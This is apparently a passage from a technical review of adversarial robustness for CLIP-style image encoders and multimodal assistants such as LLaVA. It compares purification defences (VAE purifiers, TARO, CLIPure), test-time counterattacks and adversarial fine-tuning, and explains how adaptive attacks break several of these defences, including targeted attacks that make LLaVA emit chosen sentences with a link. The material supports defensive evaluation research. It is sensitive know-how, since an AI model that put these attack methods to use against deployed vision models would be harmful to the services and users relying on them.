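The success threshold of 0.8 is too high for a test of this defence. An attack that reached 0.6 would count as a failure, although most attacks on the undefended system had succeeded before that point. Even a real photograph of the target object has a cosine similarity of only about 0.29 with its label in ImageBind. If the VAE works as intended and returns only natural-looking images, hardly any attack could reach 0.8, even if it completely changed what the image showed.

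Lowering the threshold would not have made most of these runs succeed, though, because 0.19 is well below both 0.52 and 0.29. Either the VAE really blocks perturbations or the optimisation failed. Akbarian and colleagues explain the result by saying that the VAE "disrupts the gradient flow" and keeps changes close to natural images. The first of these effects is gradient obfuscation.

A VAE has no step that should cause poor gradients. It samples its latent code by scaling Gaussian noise by a predicted spread and adding a predicted mean, so gradients pass through it as they do through any other network. Poor gradients could still come from an unsuitable step size or a software implementation that blocks them.

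The comparison with JPEG also makes the result look doubtful. Against fixed attacks, the VAE brought the embedding only slightly closer to the original than JPEG did (a cosine of 0.82 compared with 0.78). Against adaptive attacks, the cosine with the target rose to 0.40 after 200 steps with JPEG, but apparently stayed below 0.19 after 3,000 with the VAE. The VAE may be that much harder to get past, but Akbarian and colleagues themselves note that MagNet, an earlier defence that used autoencoders to detect and purify attacked images, remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

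Removing the perturbation budget would be an easy way to test whether the optimisation is at fault. The attacker could then replace the photograph with one of the target object, which the VAE would pass on nearly unchanged, at a cosine of around 0.29. If PGD still ended below 0.19, the optimisation would have to be the problem. The paper doesn't report this check, the budget used in this experiment, or whether the attacker tried more than one starting point.

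The test also leaves out the parts of the defence that gave the best results. The description doesn't mention averaging over the VAE's random draws or attacking ten copies at once, and nobody attacked through the diffusion model. Leaving out the ten copies matters less if the VAE makes them nearly identical, as its other results suggest, because an attack that gets through once would probably get through all ten times, and the vote would add little protection.

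The experiment also doesn't show that the model still matches these images to their true labels. An attack counts as failed if the image doesn't reach the target, even if the perturbation has pushed it far from its true label. Akbarian and colleagues don't report true-label accuracy for these images.

In the paper's stated setting, the attacker "cannot optimize through or modify the generative purifier". That fits the main results, which use illusions computed without the VAE, but it contradicts the attack-cost experiment, where the attacker optimizes through the VAE. The sensible reading is that the defence is meant to resist attackers who don't know the purifier, and that the adaptive test is an extra. That test is too incomplete to support the broader conclusion.

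### TTC and ATAC

Su and Balogh attacked both TTC and their own method, ATAC, with two strategies each. ATAC's decision to correct an embedding depends on whether the average cosine $\tau$ of its shifts exceeds 0.85. This on-off rule has no useful gradient, so the attackers replaced it with a smooth switch,

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(\tau-0.85)}},$$

which goes from 12% at $\tau=0.80$ to 88% at $\tau=0.90$.

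The "avoid" attack aims to mislead plain CLIP while keeping $\tau$ low enough that the correction never starts. The "lure" attack raises $\tau$ to trigger the correction and searches for a perturbation that makes the corrected embedding wrong.

The lure attack on TTC comes from the paper that introduced TTC and is meant to limit how far the defender's counterattack moves the embedding. The avoid attack raises both the classification loss and the distance the counterattack covers. All the attacks ran for ten steps at 4/255.

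| Defence | Fixed PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 79.7% | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

These are averages of the scores on the six datasets. (The averages printed in the paper differ slightly from what its own rows give, by three points for ATAC under fixed PGD.)

ATAC keeps more robustness than TTC in absolute terms. Su and Balogh call what remains nontrivial, which is generous, since ATAC's 6.3% under the lure attack on EuroSAT is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The true figure is probably lower than 7.7%, because ten steps is a short attack and the table doesn't score each image on its worse result across the two strategies.

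Avoiding the correction works less well than triggering it because, according to Su and Balogh, an untargeted attack tends to produce the consistent shifts that set the correction off. A targeted attack would have this problem to a lesser degree. Even a targeted attacker who knew nothing about ATAC reduced it to 35.4%, on a partly different group of six datasets. Su and Balogh don't report a targeted attack that also held $\tau$ down, which would be an obvious next test and the most relevant one for illusions.

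They also count the longer time needed to attack ATAC as an advantage. An attack takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 or less for TTC, but the extra half second would deter few attackers.

TTC's counterattack had a budget of 2/255 in the adaptive test, half of what it had in the fixed test, so some of TTC's decline may come from the smaller budget rather than the adaptive attack.

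### TARO

TARO, which Wesego and Rooshenas published in May 2026, is a response to the failures of DiffPure. It repeatedly moves the image towards a target that combines denoised estimates from two noise levels, as described earlier, or from three. With three levels, the target is

$$u_c+w(u_m-u_c)+w^2(u_f-u_m),$$

where $u_c$, $u_m$ and $u_f$ are the estimates from the highest, middle and lowest noise level.

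Robust accuracy depends heavily on the weight $w$. In a test of the two-level version, TARO-2, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 73.6% at $w=0.5$, 87.0% at $w=1.5$ and 55.8% at $w=3$. Accuracy on unaltered images was above 91% at both $w=1.5$ and $w=3$, so a defender who measured only that would not notice that $w=3$ was a bad choice.

Wesego and Rooshenas also tested a hybrid, TARO-2-AA, which adds the learned model of adversarial perturbations from AAOpt, their earlier purifier. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary classifier.

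| Attack | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA | AAOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, approximate gradients, 8/255 | 88.3% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| BPDA with EOT, 8/255 | 88.9% | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, gradients through every step, 128 images | 71.1% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, 64 images in three trials | – | 90.1% | 85.4% |

BPDA barely reduced TARO-2-AA's accuracy, which was 92.9% on clean inputs and 92.5% under attack in the same test. Given Lee and Kim's results, this is stronger evidence that BPDA is a weak attack than that the defence is robust.

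The main PGD test approximated the gradient of the whole optimisation with a single step. When the attacker used gradients through every step, TARO-2 fell from 88.3% to 71.1%. Score-Opt-O, an older purifier that uses one noise level at a time, got 74.2% in the same test. The difference is only four of the 128 images, but this test provides no evidence that several noise levels help on their own.

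There was an earlier hint that 88.3% was too high. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the same purifier scored only 69.2%. Wesego and Rooshenas put this down to smoother, more spread-out changes. But a change of that size spread over all 3,072 values averages only about 2.3/255 per value, which a budget of 8/255 also allows. The attacker with the 8/255 budget should therefore have found most of the same perturbations and done at least as much damage. (A penalty on disagreement between the noise levels raised the $\ell_2$ score to 89.0%, again with the approximate gradients.)

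TARO-2-AA's 87.5% is more impressive and is the best result of any purifier in these strict tests. It leads AAOpt by only about two and a half images out of 128, so most of its strength may come from the learned model of perturbations. Wesego and Rooshenas checked one likely source of bad gradients, the fact that TARO's code treats the target as a constant during each update. Removing this shortcut lowered accuracy by only one to two points in the PGD test.

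TARO still hasn't been tested with the attack that Lee and Kim recommend most strongly, PGD with EOT and gradients through the entire purifier. Wesego and Rooshenas ran PGD with approximate gradients and AutoAttack with full gradients. Against DiffPure, the choice between AutoAttack and PGD changed the result by 17 points. All the TARO results also come from its inventors, and Tramèr and colleagues have already broken thirteen defences whose inventors had run adaptive tests.

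TARO was tested on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On Imagenette, TARO-2 reached 72.3% against PGD with EOT at 8/255. These results don't show how TARO would work in front of CLIP.

### Attackers who know less

Defenders can reply that a real attacker rarely knows whether a company runs a purifier, which one it runs, or with what settings. If so, the fixed-attack scores are closer to what would happen in practice.

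An attack prepared for one purifier may fail against another. Wesego and Rooshenas took low-frequency images that had reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% and tested them on two other purifiers. Accuracy was 93.2% with AAOpt and 94.7% with TARO-2-AA, even though the attack had used the same diffusion model as TARO.

Preparing the illusions for JPEG also made them more stable under five other transformations, which counts against this reply. DI²-FGSM more than halved MAC's robust accuracy without any knowledge of the defence. So an attacker may do well by assuming that the image will be processed, even without knowing how. The two sets of results are compatible because JPEG, flips and resizing are mild changes, while AAOpt and TARO-2-AA alter the image through a long calculation that differs from DiffPure's.

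A purifier is also hard to keep secret if it is a public model. Akbarian and colleagues used a ready-made VAE with 83.65 million parameters and a diffusion model with 859.52 million, the same sizes as the corresponding parts of the first versions of Stable Diffusion. An attacker who had to guess the purifier would probably try those parts first.

Finally, an attacker who sends queries doesn't need to know about the purifier, because the model's answers already include its effect. Zhang and colleagues had some success against Amazon's Titan with queries, without knowing what happens to an image before it reaches the encoder. It isn't known whether Titan purifies its inputs, so this isn't evidence that query attacks beat purification. A random purifier would make the answers noisy and the attacker's search slower. The slowdown is easy to measure by running the same query attack on ImageBind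 with the VAE and the vote switched on, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Akbarian and colleagues report that experiment.

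## Purifying the embedding itself: the CLIPure result and its correction

The CLIPure defence's robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to zero when Wesego and Rooshenas corrected the test. Zhang, Bi and colleagues published the method in February 2025 and presented it that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They have since added an appendix that withdraws most of their robustness claims. One of CLIPure's two versions still did well against an attacker who could only send queries.

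### Two ways to move an embedding

DiffPure and similar purifiers repair the image and then encode it. CLIPure encodes the image first and then changes the embedding, without any extra training. Both versions follow the same procedure:

1. Scale the embedding to length one, because CLIP compares only directions.
2. Estimate how probable this embedding would be for an ordinary photograph.
3. Compute the gradient of that estimate (on a logarithmic scale) and move the embedding by 30 times the gradient.
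4. Go back to step 1. After ten rounds, classify the result as usual.

CLIPure-Cos uses a simple estimate, the cosine between the embedding and the text "a photo of a." with no class name. In practice it averages 80 such templates. Without a class name, the text stands for photographs in general, so moving an embedding towards it should make it more typical of a photograph.

CLIPure-Diff uses DiffusionPrior, a part of the image generator DALL-E 2 that generates CLIP image embeddings from text embeddings. The method mixes the embedding $z$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ tries to work out which noise went in. The estimate is

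$$\log p(z)\approx-\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,b)-\epsilon\|_2^2+C,$$

where $t$ is the noise level, $b$ is the embedding of the unfinished sentence and $C$ is a constant. The network learned from ordinary embeddings, so a large error suggests that $z$ is unusual. Each step moves $z$ in the direction that reduces the error.

### Why embeddings might be easier to clean

Zhang, Bi and colleagues support the idea with a bound on what they call purification risk. They describe an attack as a process that turns a clean image into an attacked one through PGD steps and a little random noise. Purification is the same process in reverse. The risk $\mathcal{R}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two processes, and it satisfies

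$$\mathcal{R}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2\Delta t\,\|\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2^2\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ben}}).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Delta t$ is the duration of the attack. The expectation is large if the probability changes steeply around attacked images. The divergence on the right measures how much attacked images ($p_{\text{adv}}$) differ from clean ones ($p_{\text{ben}}$). The bound is therefore lowest where the probability changes gently and attacked images differ greatly from clean ones.

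Embeddings should do better in both respects. Photographs fill the space of pixel values very sparsely, so their probability distribution may have sharp peaks, while embeddings have far fewer dimensions and lie closer together. CLIP also learned its embeddings from text, so an embedding with an odd mixture of meanings should be easier to recognise.

To check the second point, Zhang, Bi and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs and estimated the probabilities of the clean and attacked versions. With a diffusion model of pixels, the probabilities of the two groups barely differed. The divergence between the groups was several orders of magnitude larger with both CLIPure estimates, and intermediate with a model of image-only codes.

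The argument is limited because the formula is a lower bound, so a small value doesn't mean that the risk is small. The bound is also uninformative when its right-hand side is negative, since a divergence can never be negative. A very large $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ makes this more likely.

Encoding also can't increase the true divergence between clean and attacked images, because no processing applied identically to both groups can. The larger figures must therefore come from the estimates. They are still useful because they show that the embedding models detect a difference that the pixel model misses, and a purifier can correct only what its model detects.

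Finally, the 512 attacks were fixed attacks on undefended CLIP. They kept the pixel change within a small budget but did not limit how far the embedding moved, so the embeddings were bound to look more unusual than the pixels. An attacker who knows about CLIPure can look for a perturbation that gives an ordinary-looking embedding of the wrong class.

### The claims

The main tests used 100-step gradient attacks from AutoAttack. The table gives the original results.

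| Images and budget | Clean, no defence | CLIPure-Cos: clean | CLIPure-Cos: robust | CLIPure-Diff: clean | CLIPure-Diff: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.2% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.9% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| average of 13 sets, 4/255 | 73.1% | 73.2% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 63.3% |

CLIPure-Cos seemed to give nearly complete protection without lowering clean accuracy. The best competing defences reached 59.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and they had trained on ImageNet, while CLIPure had not. Zhang, Bi and colleagues also tried CLIPure-Cos on 13 encoders of different sizes and designs. Robust accuracy on ImageNet stayed within about seven points of clean accuracy, and the best encoder reached 79.3%. Because all the encoders shared the same test code, these results couldn't reveal a fault in that code, although they looked like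 strong confirmation.

Some of the original numbers already looked suspicious. Doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered CLIPure-Diff's average over the 13 sets only from 64.0% to 63.3%, while the average for FARE, a fine-tuned encoder, fell from 45.9% to 32.4%. On three of the sets (car models, satellite pictures and tissue samples), CLIPure-Diff scored slightly higher at the larger budget. Zhang, Bi and colleagues first attributed the result for cars to CLIPure-Diff's randomness, but now attribute it mainly to the faulty gradients.

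BPDA, the attack that uses a simplified gradient, also had almost no effect in the original tests. It left CLIPure-Diff with 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% on clean images.

### One missing setting

CLIPure's steps are computed from gradients, so an adaptive attack on it needs second derivatives. PyTorch leaves these out by default, but the `create_graph` setting makes them available.

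Zhang, Bi and colleagues had left `create_graph` off and turned on a different setting, which only keeps intermediate results in memory. DiffPure does not have this problem because its network outputs the direction of each step directly, and ordinary derivatives can pass through that output.

### Two sets of corrections

Wesego and Rooshenas, who developed TARO, repeated the AutoAttack test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the missing derivatives included. Robust accuracy was 0.0% for both versions of CLIPure. They point out that this makes robustness scores from tests with incomplete gradients unreliable, but doesn't show that every purifier that runs an optimisation on each image is ineffective.

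Zhang, Bi and colleagues corrected CLIPure's scores in the third version of their paper. That version probably appeared after TARO (Wesego and Rooshenas, May 2026), because TARO gives its own corrected scores for CLIPure without mentioning their revision.

For the new tests, Zhang, Bi and colleagues used the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, so bad gradients can't weaken it. They ran it on 512 images from each of the 13 sets at 8/255.

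| System | Clean, average | Square attack, average | Square attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 73.5% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| CLIPure-Cos | 73.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 71.1% | 59.9% | 74.6% |

CLIPure-Cos gave no protection at all. (The running text gives its CIFAR-10 result as 3.3%. For CLIPure-Diff's average the paper's table prints 59.3%, but the 13 separate scores average 59.9%, as the text states.)

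CLIPure-Diff's robust accuracy was 0.1% in a new BPDA test. The appendix doesn't specify which images or what budget the test used, and the paper's table of BPDA results still shows the old 94.6%. Even so, the 0.1% is consistent with the zero that Wesego and Rooshenas found.

The revised paper is inconsistent in other ways. A notice at the start of the experiments section warns that the results come from faulty attacks, but the abstract still reports 91.1% and 72.6%. The appendix reports the 0.1%, but its closing summary calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust".

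The new results for the fine-tuned encoders FARE and TeCoA (Mao and colleagues' model) are also doubtful. The revised table gives both a clean accuracy of 73.5%, the same as undefended CLIP. In the original table, fine-tuning had lowered average clean accuracy to 61.1% for FARE and 54.2% for TeCoA. The difference is clearest on satellite pictures, where FARE scores 18.3% in the original table and 65.4% in the revised one.

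The clean scores of FARE, TeCoA and CLIPure-Cos in the revised table are identical to two decimal places on all 13 datasets, which is very unlikely for three different encoders. The test program probably never loaded the fine-tuned weights. If so, the claim that CLIPure-Diff is more than 15 times as robust as the best fine-tuned encoder rests on a comparison with ordinary CLIP. An older table in the same paper supports this explanation. There, FARE scores 8.5% on CIFAR-10 against a gradient attack at 8/255, but in the revised table it scores only 3.3% against the Square attack, which is normally weaker.

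### Why the cosine version fails

CLIPure-Cos fails for a geometric reason. Let $a$ be the image's embedding and $b$ the embedding of "a photo of a.", both of length one. The gradient of their cosine with respect to $a$ is

$$b-\cos(a,b)\,a,$$

which contains nothing except $a$ and $b$. After any number of steps, the result therefore still has the form $\alpha a+\beta b$. Apart from a common scale factor, its score for a class with text embedding $c$ is

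$$\alpha\,(a\cdot c)+\beta\,(b\cdot c).$$

The unfinished sentence names no class, so it should be about equally close to all the class sentences, and a plot in the paper shows it in the middle of them. If so, $\beta(b\cdot c)$ adds nearly the same amount to every score, and the ranking doesn't change as long as $\alpha$ is positive. The top label therefore stays the same, even if an attacker chose it.

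The appendix explains how the embedding survives ten such large steps. The gradient of the cosine is always at right angles to the current embedding, so a step of size 30 swings the embedding round sharply, and the next step swings it back. Zhang, Bi and colleagues conclude that after an even number of steps it returns to roughly its original direction, which preserves clean accuracy. (The right angle alone doesn't explain the failure, because any estimate that depends only on direction has this property.)

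For example, suppose the embedding starts at a cosine of 0.2 with the template, an angle of 78 degrees. The first step turns it by 88 degrees, which takes it 10 degrees past the template. The second turns it back by 79 degrees, leaving it 69 degrees from the template on the original side. After ten steps it is 58 degrees away, and the result is $0.87a+0.35b$. The weight on $a$ is positive, so the ranking hardly changes. Stopping after nine steps would have made that weight negative and reversed the ranking.

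This calculation is consistent with the Square attack results, in which CLIPure-Cos and undefended CLIP had the same average. It also implies that a perturbation computed for plain CLIP should mislead CLIPure-Cos nearly as often as it misleads CLIP, so the 91.1% isn't valid even as a score against fixed attacks.

The missing second derivatives may not fully explain the inflated scores. An attacker missing only those derivatives still gets the part of the gradient that passes straight through each step. The simplest kind of BPDA uses exactly that part, and BPDA reduced CLIPure-Diff to 0.1%, so the original attack probably had a less useful gradient. Zhang, Bi and colleagues write at one point that the gradient stopped at the output of the purification loop, which would have left the attacker with no information about the image.

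Scaling the embedding to length one in each round may also have contributed. In the example, each large step makes the embedding between 5 and 29 times longer, and scaling it back shrinks the straight-through gradient by the same factor. Over ten steps, the gradient shrinks by a factor of more than a trillion, so it can round to zero in low-precision arithmetic. Including the second derivatives cancels nearly all of this shrinkage.

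If this is right, it would also explain an odd result in the original paper. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues left out the scaling, they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet, whatever settings they tried. They concluded that the length of the vectors obstructed purification, but accuracy may have been low because this was the only version of the experiment in which the attack worked properly.

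### What the query result still supports

CLIPure-Diff kept 84% of its clean accuracy under the Square attack, while CLIPure-Cos kept 5%, so the diffusion model of embeddings must somehow have made the attack's search harder.

The attack was rather weak, however. At 8/255 it left undefended CLIP with 19.9% accuracy on STL-10 and 12.1% on Caltech images, while a gradient attack had reduced CLIP to 0.0% on both at 2/255. A longer search would presumably have lowered CLIP's accuracy further, and perhaps CLIPure-Diff's too. The appendix doesn't report how many queries the attack could use.

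CLIPure-Diff also draws new noise each time it runs, which can mislead a query-based search. An attacker could average several answers for each candidate image, but this would take more queries. Without a test against this averaging, the 59.9% might reflect how much the noise disrupts the search more than how well CLIPure-Diff removes the perturbation.

Running a fixed attack on plain CLIP and then purifying the embeddings would help to separate these explanations, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for this. It does show one photograph of a valley that an attack had made CLIP label as a stupa (a Buddhist monument). After two purification steps the label was "mountain", and it later became "valley". This suggests that purification can restore some of the meaning, but one success doesn't show how often this happens.

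The average also combines very different results across subjects. On STL-10, which contains everyday objects, accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 95.5%. On satellite pictures it fell from 59.6% to 30.7%, and on tissue samples from 55.3% to 28.9%. The tissue samples fall into just two classes, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

The BPDA result shows that harmful perturbations exist for almost every image, even if a random search rarely finds them. CLIP's weights are public and CLIPure-Diff uses an existing DiffusionPrior, so an attacker could compute such perturbations on a copy of the system. The query result therefore matters mainly for services whose encoder is private and unlike any public one. Even there, an attacker might succeed by using a similar encoder, an attack the new tests don't cover.

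### The old results in later work

In their August 2025 review, Xu and Sun treat CLIPure's theory as settled. They say the risk bound explains mathematically why it is better to purify embeddings than pixels, but a lower bound can't establish that. They don't quote the robust accuracies, but they suggest adding CLIPure-Cos to a fine-tuned encoder as a second layer of defence. This would probably add very little, since CLIPure-Cos hardly changes the ranking of the labels.

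Xu and Sun also warned that researchers had mostly tested training-free defences with non-adaptive attacks, and called adaptive tests a critical next step. Wesego and Rooshenas quote the old scores only in order to correct them.

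## What purification costs in clean accuracy and computing time, compared with retraining the encoder

CLIPure-Cos was appealing partly because it took only 1.14 times as long as plain CLIP and did not reduce clean accuracy, but it gave no protection. Purifiers that rebuild the image give some protection, but they can be hundreds or thousands of times slower than CLIP, and they cause errors on unattacked images. Adversarial fine-tuning adds no running time, because the encoder keeps its size and architecture. It has usually reduced clean accuracy more than purification has, although some encoders pretrained on attacked images lose very little.

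### How a purifier damages an ordinary image

A denoiser can't reliably distinguish an attacker's perturbation from an unusual detail that belongs in the photograph. By the formula from the "shape" and "texture" example, a detail with a standard deviation of 0.1, such as the markings on a bird's wing, keeps 50% of its strength when the added noise has $\sigma=0.1$, 10% when $\sigma=0.3$ and 4% when $\sigma=0.5$.

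A real diffusion model then fills the gap with plausible detail that may belong to a similar class, so a purified image of a wolf can have a husky's face.

DiffPure's clean accuracy fell steadily as its noise level rose. Wesego and Rooshenas measured how the weight $w$ affects TARO-2 on CIFAR-10. Raising $w$ shifts the balance from the coarse estimate, made from a high noise level, to the fine estimate. The classifier scores 94.8% without purification.

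| Weight $w$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 73.6% | 57.5% |
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 91.5% | 85.9% | 63.4% |
| 1.5 | 93.1% | 87.0% | 69.3% |
| 2.0 | 93.0% | 79.7% | 72.9% |
| 3.0 | 91.5% | 55.8% | 66.3% |

The attacks used approximate gradients, so the robust accuracies are probably too high. Still, clean and robust accuracy rise together up to $w=1.5$, contrary to the usual trade-off. An image spoiled by the purifier counts as an error whether or not it was attacked. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is 89% of clean accuracy at $w=0.5$ and 93% at $w=1.5$, so most of the difference between those two rows comes from damage by the purifier. Above $w=1.5$, robust accuracy at 8/255 falls sharply and clean accuracy falls slightly. The only gain in that range is against the $\ell_2$ attack, at $w=2$.

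### Which images suffer most

Purification reduces clean accuracy more when classes are similar, so a purifier that loses little accuracy on ten classes may lose much more on a hundred. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain equally small photographs, but CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, including five kinds of tree. In Wesego and Rooshenas's tests, TARO-2 lost 4.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on CIFAR-100, AAOpt lost 2.7 and 11.9, and ADP lost 8.6 and 20.9.

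Lettering suffers too. On TextVQA, the questions about text in photographs, DiffPure cost LLaVA 16 points and the gentler DiffCAP nearly nine.

The standard benchmark is almost useless for measuring how much accuracy purification loses on medical images. Only one of the 13 image sets that researchers commonly use to test CLIP is medical. It contains tissue samples in two classes, and plain CLIP gets 52.0% of them right, which is hardly better than guessing, so a defence has almost no accuracy to lose. A purifier trained on everyday photographs might well erase the texture that a pathologist looks for, but testing this would require a classifier that can tell the two classes apart.

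The choice of generative model affects clean accuracy at least as much as the noise level does. Zhang, Bi and colleagues list DiffPure at 71.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, probably with a classifier that scores 76.5% without a purifier. When they replaced DiffPure's diffusion model with the decoder of DALL-E 2, clean accuracy was 31.2%, probably with CLIP as the classifier, which scores 74.9% without a purifier.

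Purification can also improve accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO-2 on photographs with ordinary defects, using a larger classifier. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 92.0% on images with random noise and from 75.8% to 90.5% after JPEG compression, but fell from 93.8% to 91.3% when only the brightness had changed. The loss of clean accuracy therefore applies mainly to good-quality images, and a service that receives many grainy uploads might benefit from purification.

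### Two ways to retrain CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning alternates between using PGD to find the most harmful perturbation of each training image within the budget and updating the encoder's weights to reduce that harm. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how they measure harm.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures it by classification. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the sentence for class $k$. The loss for an attacked image $z$ with true class $y$ is

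$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

This loss resembles half of CLIP's training loss, except that the texts are always the class sentences of ImageNet. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) object in *Robust CLIP* that training uses no other texts, so image embeddings may drift away from descriptions that ImageNet doesn't contain. The cosine also doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so the length can change freely during training. LLaVA and similar assistants use the embedding without normalising its length, so these changes can cause errors.

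Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It compares the attacked image's embedding with the one that the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, gives the unaltered image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

The unaltered image $x$ is one of the allowed choices of $z$, so a small loss means that the new encoder gives $x$ and every allowed perturbed version of it nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave $x$. Existing programs can then use the new encoder without being retrained.

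Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small move of the embedding also has a small effect on its cosine with any text $t$:

$$|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}.$$

If the embedding moves by 1% of its length, no cosine changes by more than 0.02. The photograph in the earlier example had cosine 0.27 with "cat" and 0.24 with "dog". A 1% move could be just enough to reverse that order, while 0.7% would be too little. The bound also holds for attacked images, with $\phi(z)$ in place of $\phi(x)$. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because training reduces the loss only on ImageNet photographs and only against the perturbations that PGD finds.

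Retraining the encoder takes little compute compared with CLIP's original training. Schlarmann and colleagues went through ImageNet twice, with ten PGD steps per image, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the original compute. A rough count gives a similar figure. Two rounds of 1.28 million photographs, with about eleven passes each, make 28 million passes, while CLIP processed 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion in total.

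### What fine-tuning costs and what it buys

The table gives averages over the 13 image sets, none of which were used for fine-tuning. The number after each name is the perturbation budget used in training, in 255ths.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
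| TeCoA-4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The two attacks, both 100-step methods from AutoAttack, used the fine-tuned encoder's own gradients. The attacker therefore knew the defence completely, which is rarely true in tests of purifiers. The encoder also has no random step or inner optimisation to obscure its gradients.

FARE-4 keeps about seven more points of clean accuracy than TeCoA-4. Its half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 is weak evidence that it is more robust, because nearly all of the lead comes from the tissue samples. FARE-4 scores 50.0% on them without an attack and 50.2% with one, as an encoder would if it gave almost every sample the same label. Without that set, average robust accuracy is 31.0% for FARE-4 and 30.9% for TeCoA-4.

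Retrained encoders, like purifiers, lose the most accuracy when classes are similar. On car models, TeCoA-4 cut accuracy from 77.9% to 37.9%, and FARE-4 cut it to 63.8%. On STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, both stayed above 93%. FARE-4 did worst on satellite pictures, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Testing only on ImageNet would miss most of these losses, since TeCoA-4 scores 75.2% there, slightly more than plain CLIP.

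Fine-tuned encoders also make LLaVA worse at reading text in images. Its TextVQA accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE-4 and to 20.7% with TeCoA-4. Purification with DiffCAP or DiffPure reduced accuracy by almost the same amounts in the same kind of test, so neither purification nor fine-tuning has an advantage in reading text. The fine-tuned encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that were not in the picture, and its score on a test of this fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE-4 and to 72.2 with TeCoA-4.

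In return, the encoders stopped a strong targeted attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, including one with a link to a website, using 25 photographs for each. The attack succeeded every time against plain CLIP at 2/255 and 4/255, but never against FARE-4 or TeCoA-4, even after 10,000 steps. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* later found that such attacks largely succeed against FARE at 8/255.

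Xu and Sun describe two other fine-tuning methods that keep the encoder close to the original. PMG-AFT penalises differences between the new and old models' predictions, and TGA-ZSR compares the parts of the image that each model attends to. LAAT and TIMA instead push the class texts further apart, on the theory that CLIP packs them so closely that a small shift of an image can change its label.

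### An uneven comparison between DiffCAP and FARE

Purification's large lead over fine-tuning in the LLaVA results for DiffCAP may partly reflect a weaker attack. At 4/255, DiffCAP's caption score was 116.9, compared with 40.9 for the fine-tuned FARE encoder. FARE's score is identical to the one in Schlarmann and colleagues' table, where the attacker used the FARE encoder's weights, while DiffCAP's attacker knew nothing about the purifier.

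Schlarmann and colleagues also ran the easier test, in which they attacked images using LLaVA with plain CLIP and then gave those images to LLaVA with fine-tuned encoders. The caption scores were 115.5 for FARE-2 and 105.3 for FARE-4. FARE-2 therefore does about as well as DiffCAP against a fixed attack, without needing a diffusion model. There is still no fair version of the harder test, in which the attacker knows about DiffCAP.

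### Encoders that trained on attacked images from the start

FARE and TeCoA fine-tune an already trained encoder on ImageNet photographs. AdvXL uses attacked images during CLIP-style training on a very large set of image-text pairs from the web, then fine-tunes on attacked ImageNet images. AdvXLCLIP skips the ImageNet stage. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) tests these encoders in LLaVA.

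The strongest untargeted attack in the study uses several correct captions or answers per image, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the images on which the first attempt failed. Caption scores are for COCO, and each task uses 500 images.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 8/255 | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
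| FARE-4 | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| classifier trained on attacked ImageNet images | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 45.3 | 22.6% | 9.4% |
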